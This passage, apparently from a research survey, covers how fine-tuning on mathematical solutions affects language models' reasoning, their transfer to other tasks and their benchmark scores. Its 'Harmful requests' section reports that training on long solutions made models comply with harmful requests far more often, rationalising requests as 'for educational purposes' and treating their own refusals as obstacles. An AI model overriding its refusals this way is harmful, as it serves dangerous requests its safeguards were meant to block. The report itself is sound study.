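The mixture included the chain-of-thought set, so its results don't show what general instructions do on their own. ShareGPT is a better test, since only about 3 percent of the conversations that Zhang and colleagues sorted were mathematical. Training on it did not improve LLaMA's score at 7 billion weights but raised it by 12.5 points at 13 billion, 11.5 at 30 billion and 9 at 65 billion. Each of these gains is uncertain because the test had only 200 problems, though all three larger models improved. The few mathematical conversations may have contributed to the gains.

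Some evidence suggests that tuning changes how well a model uses written steps more than how well it calculates. When the demonstrations gave answers without working, tuning on the seven-dataset mixture lowered LLaMA's GSM8K score from 7.0 to 4.5 percent at 13 billion weights, and from 14.0 to 10.0 percent at 65 billion. When the demonstrations included working, the same tuning raised the score by 26 points at 13 billion weights and by 9 points at 65 billion.

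Harada and colleagues found a related pattern in the training data. They measured each dataset's perplexity, which is low when a model already finds the text probable. For an answer of T tokens, it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(y_t | earlier text))

A model that gives every token a probability of 0.25 has a perplexity of 4. Datasets with lower perplexity tended to bring larger gains across the benchmarks, and perplexity predicted the gains better than answer length or similarity to the test. This is only a correlation, but one would expect it if tuning mostly draws out what a model can already do.

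None of these experiments shows that instructions without mathematics add mathematical skill to models of any size. Such instructions can hide skill a model already has, as Super-NaturalInstructions did in LLaMA at 7 and 13 billion weights, and conversations like those in ShareGPT probably bring out some of it from 13 billion upwards. The large gains in small models came from mixtures that included worked mathematics, or from developers' tuning that may have included it. For recent models with 8 billion weights or more, the safest reading is that tuning makes little difference to which problems they can solve in 20 attempts.

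## Instruction tuning on mathematical solutions

To improve a model at mathematics, developers usually train it on mathematical problems with their solutions. This nearly always raises scores on similar problems. It is less clear whether the model also improves at other tasks, such as programming, science questions or logic puzzles, and papers from 2025 and 2026 seem to give opposite answers.

### How developers make the training data

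The simplest data are solutions that people wrote. These are scarce and vary in quality. GSM8K, for example, has only about 7,500 training problems with one solution each. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) used human-written solutions from NuminaMath, a large collection of problems, and describe these solutions as typically short and sometimes missing steps.

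Two projects from 2023 made more training material from existing problems. For MetaMath, a language model rephrased problems from GSM8K and MATH and reversed some of them. A reversed version of the kite problem would give the total of 72 and ask how many kites the shop sold in April. MAmmoTH mixed solutions in words with solutions written as programs. *Integrating Arithmetic Learning Improves Mathematical Reasoning in Smaller Models* (Gangwar, Bhat and Kani, 2025) reports that the mixture worked better than either kind alone.

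A stronger model can also write new solutions, and a program can discard those with wrong answers. Gangwar and colleagues had Mistral-7B write 64 solutions to each of 6,961 GSM8K problems. After they removed wrong answers and duplicates, about 175,000 examples remained.

Newer datasets contain long chains of thought from reasoning models. Ren and colleagues had Qwen3-32B write several solutions to each problem in an open collection and kept one correct solution per problem. This gave them 20,480 examples of up to 16,384 tokens each. The filter checks only the final answer, so some faulty reasoning can get through. It also drops every problem that Qwen3-32B never solved, probably the hardest ones.

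### Plain arithmetic in the mix

Small models often set up a word problem correctly but get the arithmetic wrong. In one GSM8K problem, Dylan buys 38 chicken sausages and 6 more fish sausages than chicken sausages, and a fine-tuned model wrote 6 + 38 = 42. Gangwar and colleagues tried to prevent such mistakes with 1.3 million program-generated arithmetic problems. These covered the four basic operations, fractions and percentages, with numbers of up to seven digits. Because 90 percent of the numbers in that range have seven digits, the researchers sampled shorter numbers more often than uniform sampling would.

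They added the sums to Tülu 3, an instruction-tuning mixture of nearly a million examples that already includes mathematics, and trained GPT-2 Large (774 million weights) on the combined data. The sums raised its score from 24.5 to 36.9 percent on ASDiv and from 30.3 to 43.3 percent on MAWPS, two collections of fairly simple word problems. On GSM8K the score rose only from 15.0 to 16.3 percent, which could be chance. GSM8K problems take more steps, and adding correctly helps little if the model plans those steps badly.

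In another experiment, Gangwar and colleagues trained models on the sums first and then on GSM8K solutions. Whether the sums helped depended on the number of solutions. With the 6,961 original solutions, GPT-2 Large scored slightly lower on GSM8K than it did without the sums (7.1 against 8.5 percent). With the 175,000 generated solutions, it scored higher (24.3 against 19.9 percent). The researchers think that practice on sums makes a model harder to adapt to other work, but that a larger dataset can overcome this.

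They expect their findings to apply to larger models but did not test any. Recent base models with 7 or 8 billion weights already get nearly every simple sum right, so they would learn little from these sums.

### Short and long solutions

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?*, tested how mathematical training affects other abilities. They tuned Mistral-7B on general conversations, either alone or mixed with an equal number of mathematical examples. One mixture used MetaMath and another a NuminaMath set with solutions in code.

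They also took three models that had received other mathematical training and tuned them on the same kind of conversations. The developers of Rho-Math and DeepSeekMath had continued pretraining on mathematical text. Those of MAmmoTH2 had used about 10 million questions and answers from mathematics, science and engineering. The last column below averages eight tests of logic, science, common sense and other reasoning:

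| Starting model | Mathematical training | GSM8K | MATH | Eight other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | None | 40.7 | 12.3 | 42.9 |
| Mistral-7B | MetaMath | 72.4 | 22.5 | 41.7 |
| Mistral-7B | NuminaMath, solutions in code | 67.9 | 28.3 | 42.4 |
| Mistral-7B | MAmmoTH2 | 63.6 | 32.9 | 42.8 |
| Mistral-7B | Continued pretraining (Rho-Math) | 64.8 | 29.6 | 41.6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | None | 48.8 | 18.7 | 37.2 |
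| DeepSeek-Coder | Continued pretraining (DeepSeekMath) | 66.7 | 34.8 | 39.3 |

Tuning on MetaMath added 32 points on GSM8K and 10 on MATH but did not raise the average score on the eight other tests. Zhou and colleagues write that the MetaMath model got worse on seven of these tests and the NuminaMath model on all eight, but their figures show each getting worse on six, mostly by small amounts. Their claim that continued pretraining transfers better depends on DeepSeekMath, which improved on six of the eight tests, while Rho-Math's average fell as much as the MetaMath model's.

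Training on long solutions gave a different result. LIMO is Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct fine-tuned on only 817 mathematical problems with long, self-checking solutions. Zhou and colleagues gave both models six non-mathematical tests, and LIMO scored higher on all of them. On logic-grid puzzles, it scored 44.5 percent, compared with 26.4 percent for the original model. Its answers to science questions were also longer, at about 4,000 tokens instead of 440, so training on mathematics had changed how the model answered questions in other subjects.

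To check that length mattered, the researchers used s1.1, a similar model trained on 1,000 mostly mathematical problems, and had GPT-4o shorten its training solutions to about 420 tokens. The model trained on the long solutions scored 37.0 percent on the logic puzzles, and the one trained on the shortened solutions scored 21.1 percent. The latter did worse than the untuned model on these puzzles and on every other test except the science questions. Because the problems were the same, this is much better evidence that length matters than a comparison between different datasets.

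Reinforcement learning on mathematics also seemed to improve performance on other tasks. Qwen2.5-32B's score rose from 54.8 to 63.9 percent on questions from a logic exam and from 79.8 to 91.4 percent on programming tasks. Some of this gain may come from formatting, because the model before this training was a base model and the training penalised answers outside a box.

### The argument for on-policy training

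*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a more pessimistic view of supervised training. The researchers tested more than 20 open reasoning models on mathematics, science questions, programming, planning and ordinary instructions. Most of the models that did well in mathematics improved little on the other tasks.

Developers had built these models with different data and methods, so the survey alone could not show what caused its results. Huan and colleagues therefore trained models on mathematics alone, using either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, and found that reinforcement learning transferred better. They attribute this to on-policy training, in which a model learns from text it generates. They also found that supervised training could transfer if it was on-policy.

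A model's own text consists mostly of tokens to which it already assigns high probability, so training on it changes the weights little. A solution from another source contains more low-probability tokens, so training on it changes the weights more and can disturb skills unrelated to mathematics. Consistent with this, Huan and colleagues found that supervised training on other models' text substantially changed the trained models' internal representations and output, while reinforcement learning largely preserved both.

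### An early dip and a recovery

Ren and colleagues suspected that some earlier experiments had stopped training too early. They fine-tuned the base version of Qwen3-14B on their 20,480 long solutions. A run that ended after one pass through the data gave results similar to those of the earlier experiments. The score on AIME 2024 tripled to 44.3 percent, but science scores hardly improved, and the score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, fell from 64.2 to 54.3 percent.

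They then trained for eight passes, or 640 steps, and tested the model along the way:

| Test | Before | Step 20 | Step 80 (one pass) | Step 640 (eight passes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 77.8 | 68.2 | 91.3 | 95.1 |
| AIME 2024 | 14.7 | 25.7 | 50.7 | 66.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 37.5 | 14.8 | 43.3 | 55.1 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 41.8 | 28.3 | 49.0 | 63.3 |
| IFEval | 64.2 | 36.1 | 59.6 | 68.9 |

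(In their main results, the science score before training is 44.1, which makes the gain slightly smaller.)

By step 20 the model had learned to write long answers but not to finish them. Its answers to the science questions had grown from about 1,000 tokens to 23,000 on average. The limit was 32,768 tokens, so many answers must have been cut off. In one geometry problem at step 40, the model derived an equation it could not solve, wrote several times that it was stuck, and never gave an answer. By step 640 its science answers averaged 9,000 tokens. The early dip was therefore probably due largely to unfinished answers, and is weak evidence about the model's knowledge.

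The dip and recovery appeared in all three runs with different random seeds, and again when DeepSeek-R1 wrote the solutions. An IBM Granite model followed the same pattern. Google's Gemma 3 with 27 billion weights also ended with large gains but followed a more irregular path.

Longer training usually means both more steps and more repetition. To separate them, Ren and colleagues trained a model for 640 steps on about 2,500 examples, each seen eight times, and another for 640 steps on all 20,480, each seen once, with the same number of examples per step. The model trained on repeated examples scored 61.7 percent on AIME and 59.9 percent on the science questions, compared with 48.0 and 46.8 percent for the other. The original run, with eight passes through the full set, did better still, though it also used eight times as many examples per step. The model clearly began to overfit only after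 16 passes at double the learning rate, when that rate was not reduced towards the end.

### How extra worked steps can do harm

Takanami and Pehlevan (2026), in *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?*, offer a possible explanation for the dip. They studied a small attention model that learns linear regression, the task von Oswald and colleagues had used. Its training data are the successive estimates of a teacher that runs gradient descent. Given the examples and the current estimate, the model learns to produce the next one. In the test, it continues from its own estimates for more steps than the training data contained.

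The pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) follow the rule y = 2x. If w is the current guess for the slope, a correct step with a step size of 0.2 on the average error is

new w = 0.5w + 1

Starting from 0, this gives 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on towards 2. The +1 term comes from the examples, and in the theory the model gets that part right from the start, but it has to learn how the step depends on the current guess.

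- If it has not learned this at all, the step is w + 1. The guess grows by 1 each time and reaches 10 after ten steps, so errors accumulate.
- If it has learned the dependence wrongly, the step might be 1.5w + 1. The guess reaches 113 after ten steps, because each step magnifies the error in the one before.

The full model estimates many slopes at once and can be right in some directions and wrong in others. Let D be the number of slopes, L the number of examples in each prompt, M the number of training tasks and K the number of teacher steps per task. When these numbers are large, the model learns the correct rule if

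M × (K − 1) > D and M × (K − 1) > D²/L

The first teacher step starts from a guess of zero, so it cannot show how to use a guess and does not count. With 96 slopes, 96 examples per prompt and two teacher steps per task, the model needs more than 96 tasks, or more than 192 if each prompt has only 48 examples. A third teacher step would halve either number.

If a prompt has fewer examples than slopes, adding more teacher steps to the training data at first makes the model's errors worse. With very few steps, errors accumulate. With more steps, the model starts to rely on its own guess before it has learned to use it correctly, and errors grow exponentially. With still more, errors stay bounded, and eventually the model follows the teacher's method. Takanami and Pehlevan found a similar worsening and recovery in small models with ordinary softmax attention.

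The resemblance to Ren and colleagues' results is suggestive, but Takanami and Pehlevan changed the amount of data, whereas Ren and colleagues kept the data fixed and changed the training time. The theory cannot explain why eight passes through a small set did better than one pass through a large one, because it assumes that seeing the same teacher step twice adds no information.

### What the solutions have to contain

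Ren and colleagues also varied the training solutions. Qwen3-32B's output is a long exploration followed by a tidy solution, so they made a second dataset by deleting the exploration. A third dataset used NuminaMath's human solutions to the same problems.

The fourth contained only Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. To make 46 from 3, 7 and 25, for example, one might try 25 × 3 − 7, get 68, go back and find 3 × 7 + 25. Qwen3-32B wrote the long solutions for these puzzles as well. After eight passes, Qwen3-14B scored as follows:

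| Training data | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | Programming | Science | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8 | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Long solutions | 95.1 | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| Exploration deleted | 82.4 | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| NuminaMath solutions | 74.8 | 14.0 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |
| Countdown only | 91.5 | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |

The version with the exploration deleted controls for format because it keeps the same problems, final solutions and boxed answers. Training on it raised the AIME score by only 2 points, against 51 for the full version, so where the model puts its answer doesn't explain most of the full version's gain. Format does explain gains on some other tests. On one test of spotting false statements, the base model wrote an average of 5,300 tokens in response to yes-or-no questions. Both versions raised its score by about the same amount,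 from 54.7 percent to just over 70.

Training on Countdown nearly tripled the AIME score, although the game contains no algebra, geometry or science. The model must already have had most of the mathematics it needed, and it seems to have learned from the game to try something, check it and go back. Results from a model trained on 20,480 programming problems with long solutions support the same conclusion. It scored 95.7 percent on MATH-500 and 60.3 percent on AIME, almost as high as the model trained on mathematics. The subject of the training problems still mattered for programming, where the programming-trained model scored 66.9 percent and the mathematics-trained model 55.1 percent.

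Ren and colleagues blame the poor results with NuminaMath on the quality of its solutions. Huan and colleagues' account would predict the same result, because the tidy solutions came from a model in Qwen3-14B's own family and so were probably closer to what Qwen3-14B would have written itself. The comparison changed both the quality of the solutions and how familiar they were to the model, so it cannot show which mattered.

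### Weaker models

The same long solutions helped weaker models much less. Qwen3 with 4 billion weights still gained 15 points on MATH-500 and 23 on the science questions, but the version with 1.7 billion weights fell from 58.9 to 56.2 percent on MATH-500 and from 14.3 to 9.4 percent on science. The smaller model's science answers still averaged 28,000 tokens at the end of training. It had learned to write about checking without doing it. In one problem, it found the right candidates early, then repeated "Let me check 17, 53, 71" dozens of times until it reached the limit.

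Ren and colleagues describe the small model's gains as marginal or negative on all tests, but on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, it rose from 22.0 to 33.7 percent. It did better when trained on short solutions, with the exploration deleted, scoring 27.1 percent on the science questions and 35.6 percent on MMLU-Pro.

InternLM2.5 is larger than Qwen3-14B, with 20 billion weights, but started far behind it in mathematics. Training on the long mathematical solutions raised its MATH-500 score from 53.7 to 80.3 percent, while training on Countdown instead raised it to only 54.5 percent. This fits the idea that the game teaches a way of searching, which is of little use to a model that knows too little mathematics to search through.

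### Harmful requests

Training on long mathematical solutions also made the models comply with harmful requests more often. Ren and colleagues tested the models on 300 such requests and had GPT-4.1 grade the answers. Qwen3-14B fully complied with 20.0 percent before training and 53.7 percent afterwards. After training on a version of the solutions with the exploration deleted, it complied with 23.3 percent. Two other models also complied much more often after training on the long solutions.

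The base model often gave a short refusal. After training, the model sometimes began its reasoning with a warning, said that the request could be "for educational purposes", and then answered it. A program that searched for such phrases found this pattern in 6.3 percent of answers before training, 31.0 percent after training without the exploration and 67.3 percent after training with it. Ren and colleagues suspect that the model has learned to keep working past obstacles and treats its own refusal as one.

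The long exploration very likely caused the change, since the mathematics was the same in the comparison. Why it did so is less certain. Longer answers have more room for the phrases that the program counted. The grader also gave its worst score only to answers that completely fulfilled the request, so part of the increase could come from a more capable model giving fuller answers.

### Do the findings conflict?

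Comparing the conditions resolves much of the disagreement. Zhou and colleagues found little or no transfer from short solutions and clear transfer from long ones, and Ren and colleagues found the same difference in a different model. The two studies disagree on whether short solutions do harm. Zhou and colleagues' shortened solutions lowered most scores, whereas Ren and colleagues' tidy ones raised them slightly. One likely reason is the starting model. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had already been through extensive instruction tuning, so further training could lower its scores more than a base model's.

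The conflict with Huan and colleagues is only partly a matter of conditions. According to Ren and colleagues, the earlier controlled runs were short, and their own one-pass run reproduced the weak transfer. Their longer runs show that supervised training on another model's text can transfer widely, so on-policy training is not necessary for transfer. It may still be the safer method. Ren and colleagues also trained Qwen3-14B by reinforcement learning, on the same problems and for the same number of steps:

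| Training | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | Programming | Science | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8 | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Supervised, long solutions | 95.1 | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 86.6 | 19.7 | 44.0 | 51.2 | 65.9 |

Supervised training did much better than reinforcement learning, but it used solutions from a much stronger model, while reinforcement learning used only attempts by the model being trained. Ren and colleagues also did not give the two methods equal total computation, and they warn against drawing a general ranking from this result. Reinforcement learning still improved every score in the table, as Huan and colleagues would expect. Huan and colleagues' survey of released models remains harder to explain away, because developers have good reason to train a model for long enough before releasing it.

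A fairer test would train two copies of the same model for equally long, one on the model's own correct solutions and the other on another model's correct solutions to the same problems, with solutions of similar length. This would show whether the model's own (on-policy) solutions have an advantage once training is long enough.

### Choosing which tokens to learn from

A model trained on-policy, however, rarely learns a method it would never have tried. *What Should SFT Learn?* (Gu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the outside solutions but gives some tokens more weight in training than others. Earlier methods of this kind gave more weight to tokens to which the model already assigned a high probability. Gu and colleagues argue that an unlikely token may be what the model should learn from the solution, so they measure how much the problem statement helps predict each token.

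Before training, they run the base model over each solution twice, with and without the problem in the prompt. If a token has probability p₁ with the problem and p₀ without it, its score is

c = (log p₁ − log p₀) ÷ (−log p₀)

with anything below 0 counted as 0. The score is the share of the surprise that the problem removes. In the solution "In May it sells 48 ÷ 2 = 24 kites", the number 48 is hard to guess without the problem. If its probability rises from 0.01 to 0.5 when the model sees the problem, c is 0.85. The 24 follows from "48 ÷ 2 =" in any case. If its probability is 0.9 both times, c is 0.

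The score then sets the token's weight in the training loss:

weight = p(e^(c/λ) − 1) ÷ (1 + p(e^(c/λ) − 1))

Here p is the token's probability under the current model. The formula comes from rewarding the token in proportion to c while keeping the model's probabilities close to their current values. The parameter λ, which Gu and colleagues set to 0.3, controls how close they stay. At the start of training, the 48 gets a weight of 0.89 and the 24 gets 0, whereas ordinary fine-tuning would give both a weight of 1.

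The weight still depends on p, so the method only partly fixes the flaw it was meant to address. Suppose the math problem raises a token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01. That is a hundredfold increase, and c is 0.5, but the weight is only 0.04. Tokens in an unfamiliar step that the solution is supposed to teach could easily have probabilities like these.

The results are nevertheless strong. Gu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 30,000 NuminaMath solutions and averaged its scores on six mathematical tests:

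| Training | One attempt | At least one of 16 correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.2 | 55.6 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 19.7 | 49.4 |
| Weighted tokens | 38.5 | 63.5 |

Ordinary fine-tuning made the model slightly more reliable but reduced the range of problems it could solve in 16 attempts. The weighted version improved both. With a smaller model of 1.5 billion parameters, the weighted version also did slightly better than two kinds of reinforcement learning, scoring 31.5 percent with one attempt, compared with 28.0 and 30.5 percent.

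The comparison with ordinary fine-tuning may overstate the new method's advantage. Gu and colleagues trained for a single pass on NuminaMath solutions, and Ren and colleagues had found that short training and NuminaMath solutions each gave poor results. The method may be good at limiting the harm from such training but could help less after eight passes through long, correct solutions. Gu and colleagues also tested the method on programming, but they trained a separate model on code, so their results do not show whether mathematical training transfers better when tokens are weighted.

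The method needed little data. The smaller model scored 16.5 percent before training and 28.9 percent after training on 1,000 solutions. With larger sets of up to 100,000, its score never rose above 31.5 percent. If the model had been learning new mathematics, a hundred times as many solutions should have helped more, so most of the gain probably came from mathematical ability it already had.

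## Altered, newly written and unsolved problems as tests

A model trained on thousands of worked solutions may remember some of the answers. It may also have learned a template, such as "halve the number, then add", that it uses whenever a shop sells half as much in the second month. Amjad and colleagues warn that leaked test problems and shortcuts like these can make benchmark scores overstate reasoning.

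People learn templates too, and a template works as long as the problem fits it. A model that relies on one fails when the wording or structure changes, as may have happened to Bhāskara on LILA's held-out statistics problems. To find out how much of a score comes from memory, researchers alter known problems, write new ones, or test models on unsolved ones.

### Changed numbers, useless facts and broken methods

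The kite problem can be altered in several ways, and each catches a different mistake:

| Version | Problem | Right answer | Mistake it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A shop sells 48 kites in April and half as many in May. How many does it sell in the two months? | 72 | |
| New numbers | The same, with 86 kites in April | 129 | 72, the remembered answer |
| Irrelevant clause | The same as the original, plus "Six of the kites sold in May are red" | 72 | 66, from subtracting the red ones |
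| Old method fails | A shop sells 48 kites in April and May together, half as many in May as in April. How many does it sell in April? | 32 | 72, from halving 48 and adding |

Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple made the first two kinds of change in GSM-Symbolic (2024). They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Most models scored slightly lower on these versions, though GPT-4o's score barely changed. Adding an irrelevant clause lowered scores far more. One small model lost about 65 points, and o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, lost about 17.

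The irrelevant clauses were chosen to look as if they mattered. Pupils learn that a word problem contains only the facts they need, and a model trained on such problems could easily learn the same assumption. The drop in scores therefore shows that these models could be misled, but it is weaker evidence that they could not reason. The scores also come from 2024 models.

MATH-Perturb (2025), by Kaixuan Huang and colleagues, makes the third kind of change. It is the source of the 279 altered competition problems on which four tuned models did badly in Munjal and colleagues' tests. Each problem has a simple version, with different numbers, and a hard version that needs a different method. OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 16 points lower on the hard versions than on the originals. Some models applied the old method without checking that it still worked, and they were more likely to do this when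 the prompt included the original problem and its solution as an in-context example.

The drop alone does not measure memorisation, because the hard versions may also be more difficult to solve. Comparing scores before and after training is more useful. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Abstract to Contextual*, fine-tuned the base version of Qwen3-14B on 50,000 mathematical problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1. Its score rose from 63.5 to 85.5 percent on the simple versions and from 43.9 to 75.0 percent on the hard ones.

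The tuned model gained more on the hard versions than on the simple ones, whereas a model that had only learned more templates should have gained mostly on the simple ones. Answer format doesn't explain the whole gain either. The base model's score was 74 percent of the tuned model's on the simple versions and 59 percent on the hard ones. Those percentages would be about the same if the base model had only lost a fixed share of its correct answers to bad formatting.

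### Mathematics hidden in a story

Cao and colleagues' main work was ContextMATH, a test in which a model has to find the mathematics in a story before solving the problem. They based the stories on problems from AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and the harder levels of MATH-500. One set of stories states every condition directly. In a second set, based only on the AIME problems, the model must first work out some of the conditions. For the kite problem, such a story might say that the shop sold as many kites in April as there are hours in two days.

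One of the AIME problems is to count the ordered triples of whole numbers from 1 to 729 whose cubes add up to a multiple of 2,187, then give the remainder when that count is divided by 1,000. The numbers are the outputs of three parts of an energy system in the direct story, and the steps flown by three drones in the other. The drone story gives the limit only as a power of 3 that permits 250 steps but not 2,000, so it must be 729.

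Cao and colleagues tested 61 models. On average, open models lost 13 points on the direct stories and 34 on those with hidden conditions, while proprietary models lost 13 and 20. These are the percentages that four of the models got right:

| Model | AIME 2024 | Direct story | Hidden conditions | AIME 2025 | Direct story | Hidden conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.0 | 83.3 | 80.0 | 90.0 | 80.0 | 66.7 |
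| DeepSeek-R1 | 93.3 | 70.0 | 66.7 | 86.7 | 73.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 81.2 | 67.9 | 57.1 | 70.0 | 54.4 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 70.4 | 52.5 | 34.6 | 64.2 | 39.6 | 33.8 |

GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 attempted each problem only once, so GPT-5's loss on the direct stories from AIME 2024 amounts to just two problems. Its loss on the hidden conditions from AIME 2025 is seven problems, which is less likely to be due to chance. The newest model tested was GPT-5, from August 2025, so these scores don't show how well models from late 2026 handle such stories.

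### Misreading the story or failing at the mathematics

Cao and colleagues had GPT-5 sort the errors made by three of the models. About 80 percent were errors of formulation, in which the model turned the story into the wrong mathematical problem. The rest included mistakes in calculation or logic. But they included only stories whose original version the same model had solved. Each model had already shown that it could do the mathematics, so most of its errors were bound to be in interpreting the story.

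Models also had to write out just the mathematical problem behind each story. GPT-5 got this right 81.4 percent of the time. When it did, it found the right answer in 82.7 percent of cases, so it still made reasoning errors after reading the story correctly.

Write F for a correct formulation and R for a correct answer. Cao and colleagues compare

P(F | R) with P(F)

that is, how often the formulation was right when the answer was right, and how often it was right overall. If a model needs a correct formulation to succeed, the first number should be clearly higher. For Qwen3 with 4 billion weights, on the AIME 2024 stories, it was 85.5 percent against 64.6. For the version with 32 billion weights it was 77.2 against 77.1, so there was practically no connection. Cao and colleagues call correct formulation a prerequisite for success, but their own figures don't show this for the larger model.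 The measure is also crude, because each model wrote its formulation in a separate run from its solution.

Some of the errors may lie in the stories themselves. In the drone story, the number of steps "must remain below a certain threshold", which rules out 729 itself, while the original problem allows it. Leaving out 729 removes 12,313 of the 885,735 triples and changes the final answer from 735 to 422, so a model that took the sentence literally would be marked wrong. In another story, the time a gear takes to turn "must not exceed six rotations per minute", which confuses a time with a speed. DeepSeek-R1 did not read this as "at least ten seconds per rotation", and Cao and colleagues count that as a formulation error.

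Three experts reviewed every story and looked for ambiguity whenever Gemini or GPT-5 failed. That check would miss an ambiguous story that both models happened to answer as intended.

### Training on stories

Cao and colleagues then turned their 50,000 training problems into stories and compared three ways of training the base Qwen3-14B, all with the same number of steps:

| Training problems | AIME 2024 | Direct story | Hidden conditions | AIME 2025 | Direct story | Hidden conditions |
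|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.8 | 11.0 | 4.8 | 10.2 | 7.1 | 1.2 |
| Ordinary | 50.4 | 39.0 | 25.2 | 41.7 | 25.2 | 20.4 |
| Stories | 58.3 | 46.4 | 38.8 | 50.0 | 30.3 | 23.9 |
| Both | 56.5 | 52.5 | 38.8 | 47.2 | 34.6 | 26.5 |

Most of the improvement came from training on ordinary problems, which contained no such stories. Training on stories instead improved scores further, but it is doubtful that this taught the model to read them. On AIME 2025, it raised the score by 8 points on the original problems but by only 5 and 3.5 points on the two sets of stories. On AIME 2024, the largest gain, nearly 14 points, was on problems with hidden conditions, as would be expected if the model had learned to read the stories.

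The solutions in the two training sets also came from different models, DeepSeek-R1 for the ordinary problems and Qwen3-32B for the stories. Qwen3-32B belongs to the same family as the model being trained, and that alone could have helped, according to Huan and colleagues' account of on-policy training.

Cao and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B only to translate stories into plain mathematical problems, then gave its translations to an ordinary Qwen3-8B to solve. The average score was 53.9 percent when solving the stories directly, 48.9 percent with translations by the untrained model, and 20.8 percent with translations by the trained model. They conclude that formulation is difficult to learn from pairs of stories and translations. It seems at least as likely that the model learned to translate without reasoning first, because it had trained on short translations that contained no reasoning.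 Tuning on the short answers in Super-NaturalInstructions had done similar damage to LLaMA.

Cao and colleagues also argue that mathematical training beyond a first round of fine-tuning improves scores on ordinary problems but not on stories. One of their two examples contradicts this. When NVIDIA further trained an R1-distilled Qwen model with 7 billion weights, the model's AIME 2024 score rose from 48.8 to 69.2 percent, and its scores on both sets of stories rose by 9 or 10 points, about half as much.

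### Newly written problems

An altered problem still resembles its original. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI introduced GSM1k, a set of about 1,200 new school problems written by people to match GSM8K in style and difficulty. Several families of models did worse on it than on GSM8K, by up to about 8 points, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K's problems tended to have larger drops, which suggests that they had partly memorised those problems. Even so, the models with the largest drops solved many of the new problems, so memorisation had inflated their scores but did not account for most of them.

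School problems soon became too easy to tell strong models apart. FrontierMath, a test from the research organisation Epoch AI, consists of extremely hard problems whose answers a program can check. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* puts the best score at 2 percent before OpenAI's o3 model, 24 percent after it, and 40.7 percent at the end of 2025. Todd (2026), who had forecast 32 percent for the end of 2026, reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the best score was 94 percent by September of that year.

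Other new problems required complete proofs. In July 2025, an experimental OpenAI model reached gold-medal level on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad under the contestants' rules, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no tools or internet access, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*. For First Proof, in February 2026, mathematicians chose ten research-level problems that they had solved but not published. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that at least a couple of these had been open for years before the mathematicians solved them. An unreleased OpenAI model probably solved at least five of the ten, by the company's own count, as reported in eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*.

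These results are strong evidence that the models can solve unfamiliar problems, but little evidence of which part of the training made this possible. Scores on FrontierMath rose from 2 to 94 percent across models that differed in pretraining, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and the time they had to think. Two developers of the olympiad model told Scientific American that they trained it by reinforcement learning and, towards the end, raised the time it could think before answering to hours. One of them called the gains from the extra time surprising. Giving a model more time to think requires no change to its weights and no demonstrations.

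### Problems that nobody had solved

Producing new insights turned out to be only slightly harder for models than solving difficult problems with known answers, though Todd had expected it to be much harder. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 open problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems.

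*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63 percent of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27 percent. Complete solutions therefore cover about 6 percent of the 4,000 problems it tried. Only 78 of the results are counterexamples, so the model was not mainly searching for a single case that disproves a conjecture. Forty-two percent of the results have a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

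OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release. One had a sign error that invalidated an argument, and the other two relied on the same construction, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Leech and colleagues count 14 more that needed repairs, and they call such repairs normal in research mathematics.

A problem listed as open rules out memorisation only if it is unsolved, and lists of open problems contain mistakes. Quanta Magazine reports that a website of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős changed 111 of them from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025. Some of these had been solved years earlier. Others may have stayed open because few people had tried them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* describes a separate test, Open Problems, which is meant to avoid this by using questions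 that professional mathematicians had tried and failed to answer.

Neglect of the problems can't explain the most famous results in OpenAI's release. One is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, no fast algorithm can guarantee even a slightly better approximation than a standard method gives (unless P = NP, which few experts believe). Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years. Moshkovitz found the paper horribly written but said that it "invents a completely new bizarre code", unlike the codes researchers had used before.

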